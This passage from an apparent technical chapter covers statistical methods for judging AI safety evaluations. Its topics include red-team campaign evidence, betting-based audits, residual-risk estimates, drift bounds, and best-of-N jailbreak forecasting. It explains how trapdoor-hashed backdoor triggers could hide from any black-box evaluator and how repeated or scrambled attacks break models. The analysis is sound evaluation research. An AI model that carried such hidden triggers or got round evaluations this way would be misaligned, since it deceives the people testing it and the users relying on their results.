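In the first row, the single failure also favours the safe hypothesis. An unsafe model would fail about five of the 520 prompts on average and a safe one between two and three, so one failure is fewer than either hypothesis predicts. Kaur correctly calculates that the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as the single failure at these rates, measured by the logarithm of the ratio, but both results favour the safe hypothesis. A clean result outweighs a failure that favours the unsafe hypothesis only when p₁ is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

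### How often the search succeeds on safe models

A red team that adapts its prompts has no single failure rate per prompt. Kaur instead considers the whole campaign. Let q₁ be the probability that the campaign produces a failure in an unsafe model and q₀ the probability that it produces one in a safe model. A clean campaign then has the likelihood ratio

(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)

| Success on unsafe models | Success on safe models | Ratio after one clean campaign | Clean campaigns needed for a ratio of 1/100 |
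|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1/9 | 3 |
| 90% | 85% | 2/3 | 12 |
| 99% | 90% | 1/10 | 2 |

One clean first-row campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts when comparing failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. Five clean second-row campaigns have a combined ratio of 0.13, which is slightly weaker evidence than one clean first-row campaign. The two kinds of campaign succeed equally often on unsafe models. A red team that reports only this success rate therefore does not give readers enough information to interpret a clean result.

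A campaign can succeed on a safe model if "safe" allows some failures. For example, a developer might accept a model if experts need days of effort to get it to explain how to make a poison. A very skilled red team would then often succeed on acceptable models as well as unacceptable ones.

Kaur's claim that discrimination depends on the gap between the two success rates is only roughly true. The gap is just nine percentage points in the third row and 80 in the first, yet a clean result is stronger evidence in the third. However, even a safe model gives a clean result only 10% of the time in that row. The other 90% of the time, the campaign succeeds and the evaluator learns almost nothing, because the likelihood ratio is 99 to 90.

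### Why a campaign counts as one trial

Suppose an expert sends 100 messages, choosing each after reading the previous replies. Kaur counts this as one trial, because the messages are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. The 90% chance of finding a fault already includes the effect of all 100 messages. An evaluator who split the session into five parts and counted each part as a separate campaign would report a likelihood ratio of 1/59,049 instead of 1/9.

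A second trial means running the procedure again from the start, with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first run. Even then, the runs may not be independent. Suppose safe models never fail, and the team always finds the fault in 90% of unsafe models but has no method that works on the other 10%. A clean first campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 1/10 (unsafe to safe). Repeating the campaign adds no evidence, because any unsafe model that passed the first time will pass again. A different team with different methods would be more useful.

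Confusion about the unit also affects simpler tests. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses, so readers cannot calculate the failure rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

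### Positive controls

The evaluator can estimate q₁ by running the same procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the fault. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures detect the fault. The ten models with secret instructions that Bloom's developers tested were also positive controls.

A few controls give only a rough estimate of q₁. If a red team finds the fault in ten out of ten independent controls, the 95% lower bound on q₁ is 74% (0.05^(1/10)). Even if safe models never fail, a clean campaign could then have a likelihood ratio as weak as 0.26. To show with the same confidence that q₁ is at least 90%, the team would need to find the fault in 29 out of 29 controls, and for 99%, in 299 out of 299. Copies of one model with the same fault do not count as independent controls.

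The control also has to resemble the models of concern. Developers often create controls by training an obvious fault into a model, but an accidental fault may be harder to find. A model that recognises tests may hide a fault that the control displayed. In both cases, the measured q₁ would be too high and the clean result would look stronger than it is.

Measuring q₀ requires models that evaluators already consider acceptable, which Kaur thinks are harder to find. If evaluators can establish only an upper limit on q₀, they can use it in the formula. This gives a cautious answer, because a higher q₀ makes a clean result weaker evidence.

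### How much evidence a release requires

The strength of evidence needed for release follows from the costs of the two possible errors. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. Release has the lower expected cost when

P(unsafe) × L ≤ P(safe)

Dividing both sides by P(safe) × L shows that the odds that the model is unsafe must be at most 1/L. Those odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so the decision threshold is

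likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(L × prior odds)

The regulator in the earlier example had an L of 100 and even prior odds, so it needed a ratio of 1/100 or lower. If an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.05%, reaching that ratio takes 9,204 clean prompts. Three independent campaigns that find nothing would also be enough, if each succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% against a safe one. If the regulator starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the model is unsafe, the required ratio rises to 0.09 and two such campaigns are enough. At prior odds of 1 to 100, the required ratio is 1, so the regulator would release the model even without a test, and testing is useful only because it might reveal a failure.

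If releasing an unsafe model is 10,000 times as bad as a delay, the likelihood ratio needed at even prior odds is 1/10,000. Reaching it takes five clean campaigns of the stronger kind, or 23 with success rates of 90% and 85%. People who disagree about how bad each outcome is or about the prior odds will set different thresholds, but they can all use the same likelihood ratio if the evaluator reports it.

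### Betting against the model

Kaur's method treats a campaign as a single result and needs estimates of q₁ and q₀. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses each result within a campaign and needs neither estimate. It is meant for audits in which people check perhaps 10 to 50 cases, choose each one in light of earlier results and stop when they like. Ordinary significance tests do not allow this kind of stopping, because a tester who recalculates after every case and continues until the result is significant will eventually succeed, even if the model meets the required standard.

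The method tests two null hypotheses, which are claims that a test tries to reject. Both use a required pass rate, such as 90%, and a minimum group size, such as 5% of expected use. A failure mode is a group of at least that size whose pass rate is below the required rate.

- **The model's null:** The model has no failure mode.
- **The auditor's null:** By the end of a budget of m tests, the auditor will have settled on failure modes, and every group it chooses from then on will be one.

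The auditor tests the model's null by placing a series of bets:

1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. Choose a group of inputs, using any earlier results.
3. Draw a case at random from that group and score the response.
4. Multiply the stake by the probability of this result at a suspected lower pass rate, divided by its probability at the required pass rate.
5. Continue or stop at will. If the stake reaches 20, reject the model's null.

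Suppose the required pass rate is 90% and the auditor suspects a pass rate of 60%. A failure multiplies the stake by 0.4/0.1, or 4, and a pass multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or 2/3. If five cases give a failure, a pass, a failure, a pass and a failure, the stake goes from 1 to 4, 2.7, 10.7, 7.1 and 28.4. After five cases, the auditor can reject the claim that the model has no failure mode.

A model that meets the standard will cause a false alarm at most 5% of the time. If a group's pass rate is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 4, which is 1. If the pass rate is higher, the average is below 1, so no way of choosing groups can make the stake grow on average. If the stake had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, an auditor who stopped at that point would end with more than 1 on average, which is impossible.

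The stake is a likelihood ratio, so it is subject to the earlier limit on misleading ratios, which holds even when testers choose when to stop. Zhou and colleagues extend this limit to auditors who also choose which groups to test. The limit applies only to a single continuous series of bets. If an auditor runs 20 independent audits of good models and publishes only the one with the strongest evidence against a model, the chance of a false alarm can be as high as 64%.

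The suspected pass rate affects how quickly the auditor finds a real fault. If a group's true pass rate is 60%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about ten cases. If the true rate is 80%, still below the required 90%, the stake tends to shrink over a long series. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tried versions that estimate the pass rate from earlier results. Some versions divide the stake among many possible starting points so that early losses do not use it all up.

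Cases still have to be drawn at random within the chosen group. Suppose 95% of requests in a group pass, but the auditor knows three that fail and tests only those. The stake would reach 64 and seem to prove that the group is a failure mode. If a person or another model writes the cases, the result applies to the mix that writer produces. Zhou and colleagues note that a failure mode found this way may make up less of real use than the minimum group size.

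### When an auditor can declare a pass

The auditor can report a failure mode at any time but has to wait until the end of the budget to declare a pass. Zhou and colleagues prove that, before test m, a valid procedure's chance of correctly declaring a pass cannot exceed its permitted chance of wrongly declaring one.

To see why, imagine two audits of up to 40 tests each that choose the same groups for the first 30. After that, the auditor finds a failure mode and keeps testing it in the first audit, but never finds one in the second. The evidence after 30 tests has the same distribution in both audits, so any rule for passing a model early will do so equally often in both. If the rule wrongly passes the first model at most 5% of the time, it also passes the second no more than 5% of the time.

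Once the budget is spent, the auditor can bet in the opposite direction, on a pass rate above the requirement. With a requirement of 90% and a suspected rate of 95%, each pass multiplies the new stake by 1.056 and each failure halves it, so the stake reaches 20 after 56 passes in a row. Safety standards are usually much stricter. If the required pass rate is 99.9% and the auditor bets on 100%, reaching 20 takes 2,995 passes in a row, the same number the earlier zero-failure formula gives.

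Even then, rejecting the auditor's null is evidence only that this auditor had not settled on failure modes, which may be due more to the auditor's strategy than to the model. An auditor who tested only cooking questions would pass a model that gives instructions for poison. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass would rule out failure modes if the auditor had an unlimited budget and a strategy certain to settle on failure modes whenever any existed. Their proof does not establish how large a real budget has to be.

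### Two trials of the betting method

In their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 448 science questions from GPQA, a graduate-level test. They simulated the answers by assigning each subject and level a probability of being correct. Chemistry was a failure mode in three versions, with accuracy of 25% to 40% in the worst and 60% to 77% in the mildest. A fourth version had no failure mode. The required accuracy was 85%, and an audit could check up to 250 questions. The researchers ran each version 100 times.

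The adaptive auditor was not given each question's subject. After each result, it retrained a group of small neural networks to predict from a question's text whether the model would get it wrong. It found failure modes much more often than auditors that followed a fixed plan, such as sampling evenly from every subject and level. The best version combined an estimated pass rate with many possible starting points. An auditor given the fault's location could prove the fault existed with as few as 15 to 25 questions.

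The auditors with fixed plans often declared a pass even though the model had a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues consider these passes mathematically correct, because the auditors had not found the failure mode, but warn that readers could mistake them for proof that the model was sound. When the model had no failure mode, the adaptive auditors needed more questions to declare a pass, because they kept choosing the questions on which the model did worst.

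The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and drug use, from hospital notes. Experts had checked 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, above the required rate of 83%, but 11 categories fell below that rate, and the worst reached only 58%.

The same version of the method again did best, apart from an auditor that was given the weak categories in advance. Using only the text, the adaptive auditor learned to sample weak categories more often, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled. This is good evidence that the method can find common weaknesses in a real system.

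Neither experiment covered rare dangers, because both counted only groups that made up at least 5% of the inputs. Each hospital category is about 3.6% of the comparisons, so the worst category alone is too small to count as a failure mode. The two worst combined do count, with about 7% of the comparisons and an average accuracy of 63%.

The minimum group size can hide serious faults. Suppose risky requests are 1% of real use and an assistant gives dangerous instructions in reply to half of them. The worst group that makes up 5% of use includes all the risky requests and four times as many harmless ones, so its failure rate is 10%. If the required pass rate is 90%, the assistant counts as having no failure mode.

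Evaluators can choose a smaller minimum size and a stricter pass rate, since the betting method works with any values. For example, an auditor could test the claim that the assistant passes 99.9% of the time on every group making up at least 1% of use, by betting that the pass rate is 99%. If the assistant fails on 1% of risky requests, the stake would typically reach 20 after about 200 random tests of those requests. The auditor first has to suspect a problem with that group and have enough real requests from it to draw a random sample.

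### Estimating what the search has not found

Software testers have tried to use the variety of what a search has found to estimate how much it has missed. Much of this work concerns fuzzing, which looks for faults by automatically running software on huge numbers of generated inputs. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains how to apply the Good-Turing estimate, introduced earlier for unlisted kinds of request, to a fuzzing campaign that has found no fault.

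*STADS* (2018) compares this kind of testing to an ecologist's search for species, with each distinct program behaviour as a species. Dividing the number of behaviours seen exactly once by the number of runs estimates the chance that the next run shows a new behaviour. The residual risk, which is the chance that the next input reveals an undiscovered fault, cannot exceed that chance, because triggering such a fault is itself a new behaviour.

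The estimate has a known error limit when the runs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. As *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) sets out, a result by McAllester and Ortiz implies that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the error after N draws is at most

1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N)

At 95% confidence, this limit is about 16 percentage points for 1,000 draws and 0.5 points for a million. Actual errors may be much smaller, but the formula cannot guarantee that an undiscovered behaviour has a probability below one in a million.

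The estimate can also be far too high when new behaviours appear together. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) describe an imaginary program in which the hundredth run enters a long, unexplored section of code. The number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so the estimate becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such element. Three of the 100 runs do, which gives a more sensible estimate of 3%.

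Applying either method to a language model requires a definition of "new behaviour". Fuzzers can record which parts of a program's code have run, but conversations have no such natural units. An evaluator who sorts replies only into "refused" and "complied" will soon see both many times and get an estimate of zero. Finer categories produce a higher estimate for the same conversations.

### How adaptation biases the estimate

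Many modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and create further inputs by changing it. *Security Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (Liyanage, 2021) explains that each addition changes the distribution of later inputs, so the chance of finding a particular fault rises during the campaign. The Good-Turing estimate assumes that this chance stays the same.

Suppose a red team sends 9,000 ordinary prompts and sees no new behaviour towards the end. It then discovers a style of role-play and sends 1,000 prompts using it, which reveal 50 new behaviours once each. If every other behaviour observed has appeared more than once, the estimated chance that the next prompt reveals a new behaviour is 50/10,000, or 0.5%, for the whole campaign. The estimate from the role-play prompts alone is 5%, which is a better guide to the next role-play prompt. Including the earlier prompts lowers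 the estimate tenfold, which makes the search look closer to complete than it is.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. They found that standard estimates substantially understate the residual risk of adaptive campaigns. An engineer who stops when the estimated risk reaches an acceptable level might have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to reach that level.

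Better corrections exist, but they are still inaccurate. Lee and Böhme compared three estimates designed for adaptive fuzzing on eight real programs over 24 hours. One was too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program and about 2,600 on average. The other two, which combine separate estimates for each starting input, were too high on average, by factors of about 70 and 33. An estimate that is too high wastes testing time, while one that is too low can lead a developer to release software with undiscovered faults.

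A red team can avoid the bias by using an automated search to develop its attacks and then freezing the program that writes them. If the frozen program generates new prompts independently, they come from a fixed distribution, so the usual formulas apply again. If none of 3,000 such prompts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one will is 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 10,000 prompts from the same program would still succeed about ten times.

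## Do conclusions from random samples survive an adversary?

If a random sample of 3,000 requests contains no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, but only for the population the requests came from. After release, ordinary use can drift from that population, for example because a new group of customers arrives. An attacker can also study the model and choose an input that makes it fail, or try the same harmful request thousands of times until one attempt succeeds. The bound remains quite reliable under modest drift but is very unreliable under attack.

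### When ordinary use drifts

Let P(x) be the probability of input x when the evaluator drew the sample, P′(x) its probability later, and f(x) the chance that a response to x is a failure. Suppose no input becomes more than M times as common, so P′(x) ≤ M × P(x) for every x. Multiplying both sides by f(x) and adding up over all inputs gives

Σ P′(x) f(x) ≤ M × Σ P(x) f(x)

The left side is the new failure rate, and the sum on the right is the old one. The failure rate therefore rises at most M-fold, where M is the largest importance weight. An upper bound of 0.1% on the old rate becomes a bound of 1% on the new rate if M is 10, and 10% if M is 100. If M is 1,000, the bound is 100%, which holds for any failure rate. To keep the bound on the new rate at 0.1%, the evaluator needs M times as many clean draws at the start, or about 30,000 for M = 10.

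Another bound uses the total variation distance d, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other:

d = Σ max(P′(x) − P(x), 0)

No input can fail more than 100% of the time, so the inputs that became more common can add at most d to the failure rate. The new rate is therefore at most the old rate plus d. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves both inequalities for the rate at which a classifier declines to answer, and the same proofs work for failures.

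Which bound is tighter depends on the kind of drift. Suppose risky requests grow from 1% to 3% of use while the mix within each group stays the same. Then M is 3 and d is 2 percentage points, so an initial bound of 0.1% becomes 0.3% by the first method and 2.1% by the second. Suppose instead that a new feature attracts a kind of request that nobody sent before, and these requests make up 0.5% of use. Then M is infinite, so only the second method works, and it gives a bound of 0.6%.

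Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, use a measure that combines the two, the excess of the new distribution over k times the old one. For any k of at least 1,

new failure rate ≤ k × old failure rate + Σ max(P′(x) − k × P(x), 0)

If both changes happen at once, setting k to 3 gives a bound of 0.3% + 0.5%, or 0.8%. Using the distance d alone would give a bound of 2.6%.

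Developers can rarely measure M or d directly, because most long messages occur only once. They can compare the shares of broad topics, but this misses changes within a topic, such as chemistry students starting to phrase their questions as role-play. The distance between topic shares is never larger than the distance between the full distributions, so it may understate d. The bounds are more useful for planning. A company that can accept a failure rate of 1% and has an upper bound of 0.1% knows its conclusion would still hold if any kind of request became ten times as common.

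All of this assumes that f(x) stays the same. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes covariate shift, in which only the mix of inputs changes, from concept drift, in which the response to a given input changes too. A developer can cause concept drift by updating the model or rewriting its standing instructions. Reweighting the old results can't correct for that, so the evaluator has to test again or model the change explicitly.

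### When an attacker chooses the input

An attacker can send the same failing input x* every time. Then M is 1/P(x*) and d is 1 − P(x*). If x* made up one request in a billion, M is a billion and d is almost 1, so neither bound is useful. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an adversary who finds a single error can repeat it. A classifier that must answer every input therefore cannot guarantee a low error rate against such an adversary unless it makes no errors.

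When a system faces an attacker, the developer needs to know whether the attacker can find a failing input at a cost they would accept. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability r, the expected cost of the first success is c/r. A random sample of ordinary requests estimates their failure rate p, which can be very different from r.

An attacker can always imitate ordinary users, so finding a failure by the cheapest method costs at most about c/p, where c is the cost of one attempt and p is the average failure rate. At one cent per attempt and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that is $100. At a failure rate of one in a billion, imitating ordinary users costs $10 million. But if all the failures occur when somebody writes in the style of an old legal document, an attacker who tries a hundred styles may find a failure for a dollar. The average failure rate therefore gives an upper bound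 on the attacker's cost but no lower bound. Once somebody publishes an input that causes a failure, the next attacker pays for only one attempt.

### Triggers that are rare in testing

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves limits on the guarantees that any analysis of the same tests can give when the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs. The unsafe model in the proofs behaves exactly like a safe one except on a set of trigger inputs, which make up a share ε of the test distribution and a larger share δ of deployment. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested mostly in dry weather and then sold to someone who drives only in a snowy region.

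Let L be the difference in failure rate between triggers and other inputs, and m the number of random tests. The argument compares the safe model with the unsafe one:

1. Each test hits a trigger with probability at most ε, so all m tests miss the triggers with probability at least (1 − ε)^m.
2. If they all miss, the two models give the same results. If both models were equally likely beforehand, the evaluator can only guess between them and is wrong half the time.
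3. The models' failure rates in deployment differ by at least δL. An estimate closer to the wrong model's rate is off by at least half of that.

Multiplying the three factors gives a minimum for the expected error, which applies to at least one of the two models whatever method the evaluator uses:

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

Suppose triggers make up 1 in 10,000 test inputs and 20% of deployment inputs, and the unsafe model fails on every trigger and on nothing else. Its failure rate in deployment is then 20%. The expected error is at least 4.5 percentage points after 1,000 random tests, 1.8 points after 10,000, and about 0.25 points after 30,000.

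The drift bound leads to the same conclusion. Triggers become 2,000 times as common in this example, so a bound of 0.1% from 3,000 clean tests becomes 200%, which rules nothing out. By Srivastava's theorem, no other estimate from those tests could avoid the problem.

The theorem is too favorable to the evaluator in one respect, because its proof compares two fully specified models and so assumes the evaluator already knows δ. In practice, engineers who see the car fail in snow learn that snow is dangerous, but not how often a particular customer will drive in it, and they could not learn this by running more tests from the same distribution.

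### Triggers without any pattern

An evaluator who can choose each test in light of earlier results might hope to find the triggers faster. Srivastava rules this out for triggers that have no pattern. In this construction, a hash function gives each input a number between 0 and 1, in such a way that the numbers of any m inputs are independent. Inputs with a number below ε are triggers. Earlier results then contain no hint about where to look next, so each new test hits a trigger with probability ε however the evaluator chooses it. The chance of any hit in m tests is at most mε, and the minimum expected error is

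(εL/4)(1 − mε)

This expression is far smaller than the formula for random tests because it contains ε in place of δ. With ε at 1 in 10,000, L at 1 and 1,000 tests, it comes to about 0.002 percentage points, or 23 failures in a million requests. The value is small because a hash hides triggers from users just as well as from evaluators. Averaged over the possible hash functions, triggers make up a share ε of any deployment distribution, so the safe and unsafe models differ by only about 100 failures in a million requests. That is still too many if each failure could kill people, but it is far fewer than from a model that looks safe in testing and then fails a fifth of the time.

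The large gap returns only if somebody knows where the triggers are. Srivastava shows how this could happen using a trapdoor function, which is practical to reverse only with a secret key. The model uses the function to check for triggers, and whoever holds the key can turn any request into a trigger. An evaluator with realistic computing power would have a negligible chance of finding one. The proof requires that the evaluator cannot compute the function even in the forward direction, because otherwise they could easily produce a trigger.

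How much a search can achieve depends heavily on whether real failures are like this. Srivastava accepts that the bounds concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models have such triggers. Ordinary failures usually have some pattern, which is why guided searches find them much faster than random tests, and why one style of role-play can get a model to comply with many different harmful requests. But the pattern can be quite irregular, as Angell and colleagues found when they reworded requests.

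A trigger with no pattern at all is most plausible as a deliberately planted backdoor. Srivastava lists several backdoor defences that look for traces, such as clusters in the model's internal activity, and explains why a hash trigger would leave none. The theorem about chosen tests is too pessimistic a guide to red teaming for accidental faults. The theorem about random tests is more relevant to such faults because it holds whether or not the triggers have a pattern.

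Srivastava suggests solving this problem with a probe, a program that reads the model's internal activity and flags triggers. If the probe is right 90% of the time both on triggers and on other inputs, the theorem guarantees an estimate within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, from about 62,000 deployment inputs and as many test inputs. But an evaluator who could run the model on deployment inputs and score the replies would need only about 740 random inputs for the same guarantee. The probe is therefore useful mainly when the evaluator can see what users ask but cannot score the replies.

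### Sampling while an attacker watches

After release, a developer can also pick live conversations at random for human review. Attackers may notice which conversations the reviewers picked, for instance because their accounts get suspended, and change what they send next. In *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019) asked whether the sample would still resemble the traffic.

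They treat the problem as a game. In each round the adversary submits an item, the sampler decides at random whether to keep it, and the adversary sees the result before choosing the next item. In their simplest attack, the items are numbers between 0 and 1, and the adversary starts with 0.5. If the sampler keeps a number, the adversary moves to the middle of the remaining range above it, and otherwise to the middle of the one below. Every new number is then larger than all those in the sample and smaller than all those the sampler rejected. The final sample is therefore exactly the smallest numbers submitted, so its median is almost useless for estimating the median of the whole stream. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) still uses this attack to introduce the subject.

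The attack halves the range in every round, so after 1,000 rounds the adversary needs numbers with about 300 digits. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev proved that a large enough sample is safe when the number of possible distinctions is limited. Suppose the sample should reproduce the shares of G different groups of items, each to within an error t, with probability at least 1 − γ. It is enough to keep a uniform random sample of

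k ≥ 2 [ln G + ln(2/γ)]/t²

items. For 1,000 groups, an error of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, k is about 8,500. For a million groups it is about 14,000, because the size grows only with the logarithm of G.

Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) later showed, in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, that samples of a fixed size can stay representative, however long the stream, if and only if the collection of groups has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner by presenting examples one at a time. If each group is all the numbers below some threshold, and there are a million possible thresholds, the dimension is about 20. If the threshold can be any number between 0 and 1, the dimension is infinite, which is why the halving attack works.

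This result carries over well to language models. A reviewer who wants only the overall failure rate needs just one group, the conversations in which the model failed, so G = 1. For an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the formula then requires about 74,000 conversations. A standard bound, which assumes that traffic does not react to the sampling, requires about 18,000. The guarantee against an adaptive attacker therefore requires reviewing about four times as many conversations, but it needs no assumption about how language models work.

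This guarantee has two serious limits. The error t is a fixed number of percentage points, so measuring a failure rate to within 1 in 10,000 would take over 700 million conversations. The guarantee also covers only the traffic that users actually sent. If an attacker behaves well in March and attacks in April, a sample from March accurately shows harmless traffic but misses the attack. For the same reason, the guarantee does not extend from tests run before release to attackers who arrive afterwards.

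### Classifiers that may decline to answer

Goldwasser and colleagues do give a guarantee for inputs that nobody has sampled, but only for a classifier that may abstain. Their classifier sorts inputs into two classes, such as harmful and harmless. The attacker can choose the new inputs with full knowledge of the classifier and its training data. The procedure, which they call Rejectron, has four steps:

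1. Train a classifier on n labelled examples.
2. Collect n new inputs without labels, any of which an attacker may have chosen.
3. Search the same family of classifiers for one that agrees with the first on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. Abstain on every input where the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such classifier remains.

The method assumes that some classifier in the family is perfectly correct. That classifier agrees with the first one on all the training examples. If the first classifier still misclassified many of the new inputs, the correct one would disagree with it on those inputs and would qualify in step 3. The search therefore cannot end while many errors remain. If an attacker repeats one mistake thousands of times, the disagreement becomes easier to detect.

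With probability at least 1 − γ, the share of new inputs that the classifier gets wrong is at most

√((2D/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/γ)

The same limit applies to the share of inputs that the attacker did not change but the classifier declines to classify. D is the VC dimension of the family, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. For D = 10 and 95% confidence, the limit is 17% with 10,000 examples and 2% with a million.

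In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters. They tested it on many copies of letters it had misread, and separately on a mixture that included capitals. A related version of the method kept its accuracy high and declined to classify most of the misread letters and capitals.

When a classifier can abstain, drift can still raise the rate of declined inputs by as much as d, but the error rate stays low. If an attacker sends every input, the classifier may decline all of them. Kalai and Kanade therefore count each abstention as a loss. Suppose declining an input is a tenth as bad as getting it wrong, D is 10, n is 10,000 and an attacker replaces 5% of the inputs. The total loss is then at most equivalent to an error rate of 3.4%, including 0.5 percentage points for abstaining on the replaced inputs.

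Several of the assumptions fail for a chatbot. A question can have many acceptable answers, users expect a reply without waiting for thousands of other requests to come in, and the family of possible language models is far too large for the formula to give a useful number. A filter that flags harmful requests fits the assumptions better, since it sorts inputs into two classes and can pass doubtful ones to a person. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running an offensive-image detector once a day and flagging the declined images for inspection. Even so, a filter with a VC dimension of 1,000 would need about 600 million labelled examples to lower the limit to 1%, and people would have to agree on what counts as harmful.

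*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a later method for models that generate content. The method combines several models into a system that either produces an output or abstains. The system's risk stays close to that of the safest models in the group, even if nobody knows which those are. It requires each model's output probabilities, and it will abstain too often unless the safe models overlap in what they would produce. It can work on one prompt at a time, so it needs no assumption about which prompts an attacker will choose. However, it does not protect against a jailbreak that works on all the models.

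### When an attacker keeps trying

If an attacker makes N independent attempts at one harmful request, each with a probability p of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N, by the earlier formula for attack success rates. This is never more than N × p. Retrying therefore raises the average failure rate across requests at most N-fold, just as drift raises it at most M-fold. A 0.1% bound from a random sample reaches 100%, and so guarantees nothing, at 1,000 attempts per request, or at 100 if attackers also make the worst requests ten times as common.

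The true curve can lie well below this limit because p varies from request to request. In both cases below, a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average.

| Attempts per request | Requests broken if p is 1% for all | Requests broken if p is 1.99% for half and 0.01% for half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 44% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 55% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 82% |

When p varies between requests, the vulnerable ones break early and the rest are much harder to break. An evaluator who applies the average p to every request will therefore overestimate how many requests repeated attempts can break. Treating a request as unbreakable because 100 attempts failed is the opposite mistake, since its p may still be 1 in 1,000.

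Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a forecasting method called SABER that avoids both mistakes. It assumes that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The curve's shape depends on two numbers, α and β, and a small α means that many requests have a p close to zero. The average chance that all N attempts fail is then approximately

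[Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies the share of unbroken requests by 10^(−α). If every request had the same p, that share would shrink exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives the same power law for repeated attempts at benchmark problems, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) also contrasts it with exponential decline.

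SABER works in three steps:

1. Make n attempts at each request and count the successes.
2. Find the α and β that make those counts most probable. This allows for the chance that a request with no successes has a small p and not a p of zero.
3. Take the share of requests still unbroken after n attempts and multiply it by (n/N)^α to forecast the share still unbroken after N.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using 12 combinations of three automated attacks, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. They ran 10,000 attempts at each request to find the true rates, then used only 100 attempts per request to forecast the share of requests for which at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which put each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N as p, had an average error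 of 12.04 points.

The results for ADV-LLM, an attack that adds a machine-written string to each request, show where the difference comes from. For GPT-4.1-mini and one of the judges, 1,000 attempts broke 75% of requests. The simple method forecast 63% because it counted every request without a success as unbreakable. SABER estimated α at 0.16 and forecast 74%.

The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. With a single attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM succeeded more often than an attack that randomly scrambles and capitalises letters. By 15 attempts the scrambling attack was ahead, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of requests. Llama-3.1-8B looked fairly robust to scrambling at first, as the fitted values imply a success rate of about 5% per attempt. After 1,000 attempts, however, the attack had succeeded on 98% of requests.

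These results are good evidence for forecasting over a tenfold increase in attempts, but not over the much larger increases a determined attacker could make. The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in only 9 of the 12 combinations. The forecasts were more often too low than too high, and the largest error was a forecast of 83% when the true figure was 89%. Feng and colleagues used one set of requests and did not test the most expensive frontier models. Their attacks also wrote a new prompt for each attempt, so p describes a harmful request together with a method of attack, not one fixed input.

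The judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, 1,000 attempts will appear to break 63% of requests on a model that never fails. The two judges in the experiment disagreed by almost ten percentage points on the share of requests the scrambling attack broke on Llama-3.1-8B, a gap larger than any of SABER's errors.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) had already used a similar method in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. A common alternative is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the success rate and the number of attempts, and they explained why this is often inaccurate. The fitted points come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and the early part of a curve may have a different slope from the rest. They also recommend spending more of the budget on requests for which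 no attempt has yet succeeded, because these determine the success rate after many attempts.

Both methods assume that p stays fixed from one attempt to the next. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attackers who use the model's earlier replies to improve their next prompt. Such an attacker can do at least as well as one who repeats the same method, and may need far fewer attempts than forecast.

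## What if the model or its developer responds to the choice of cases?

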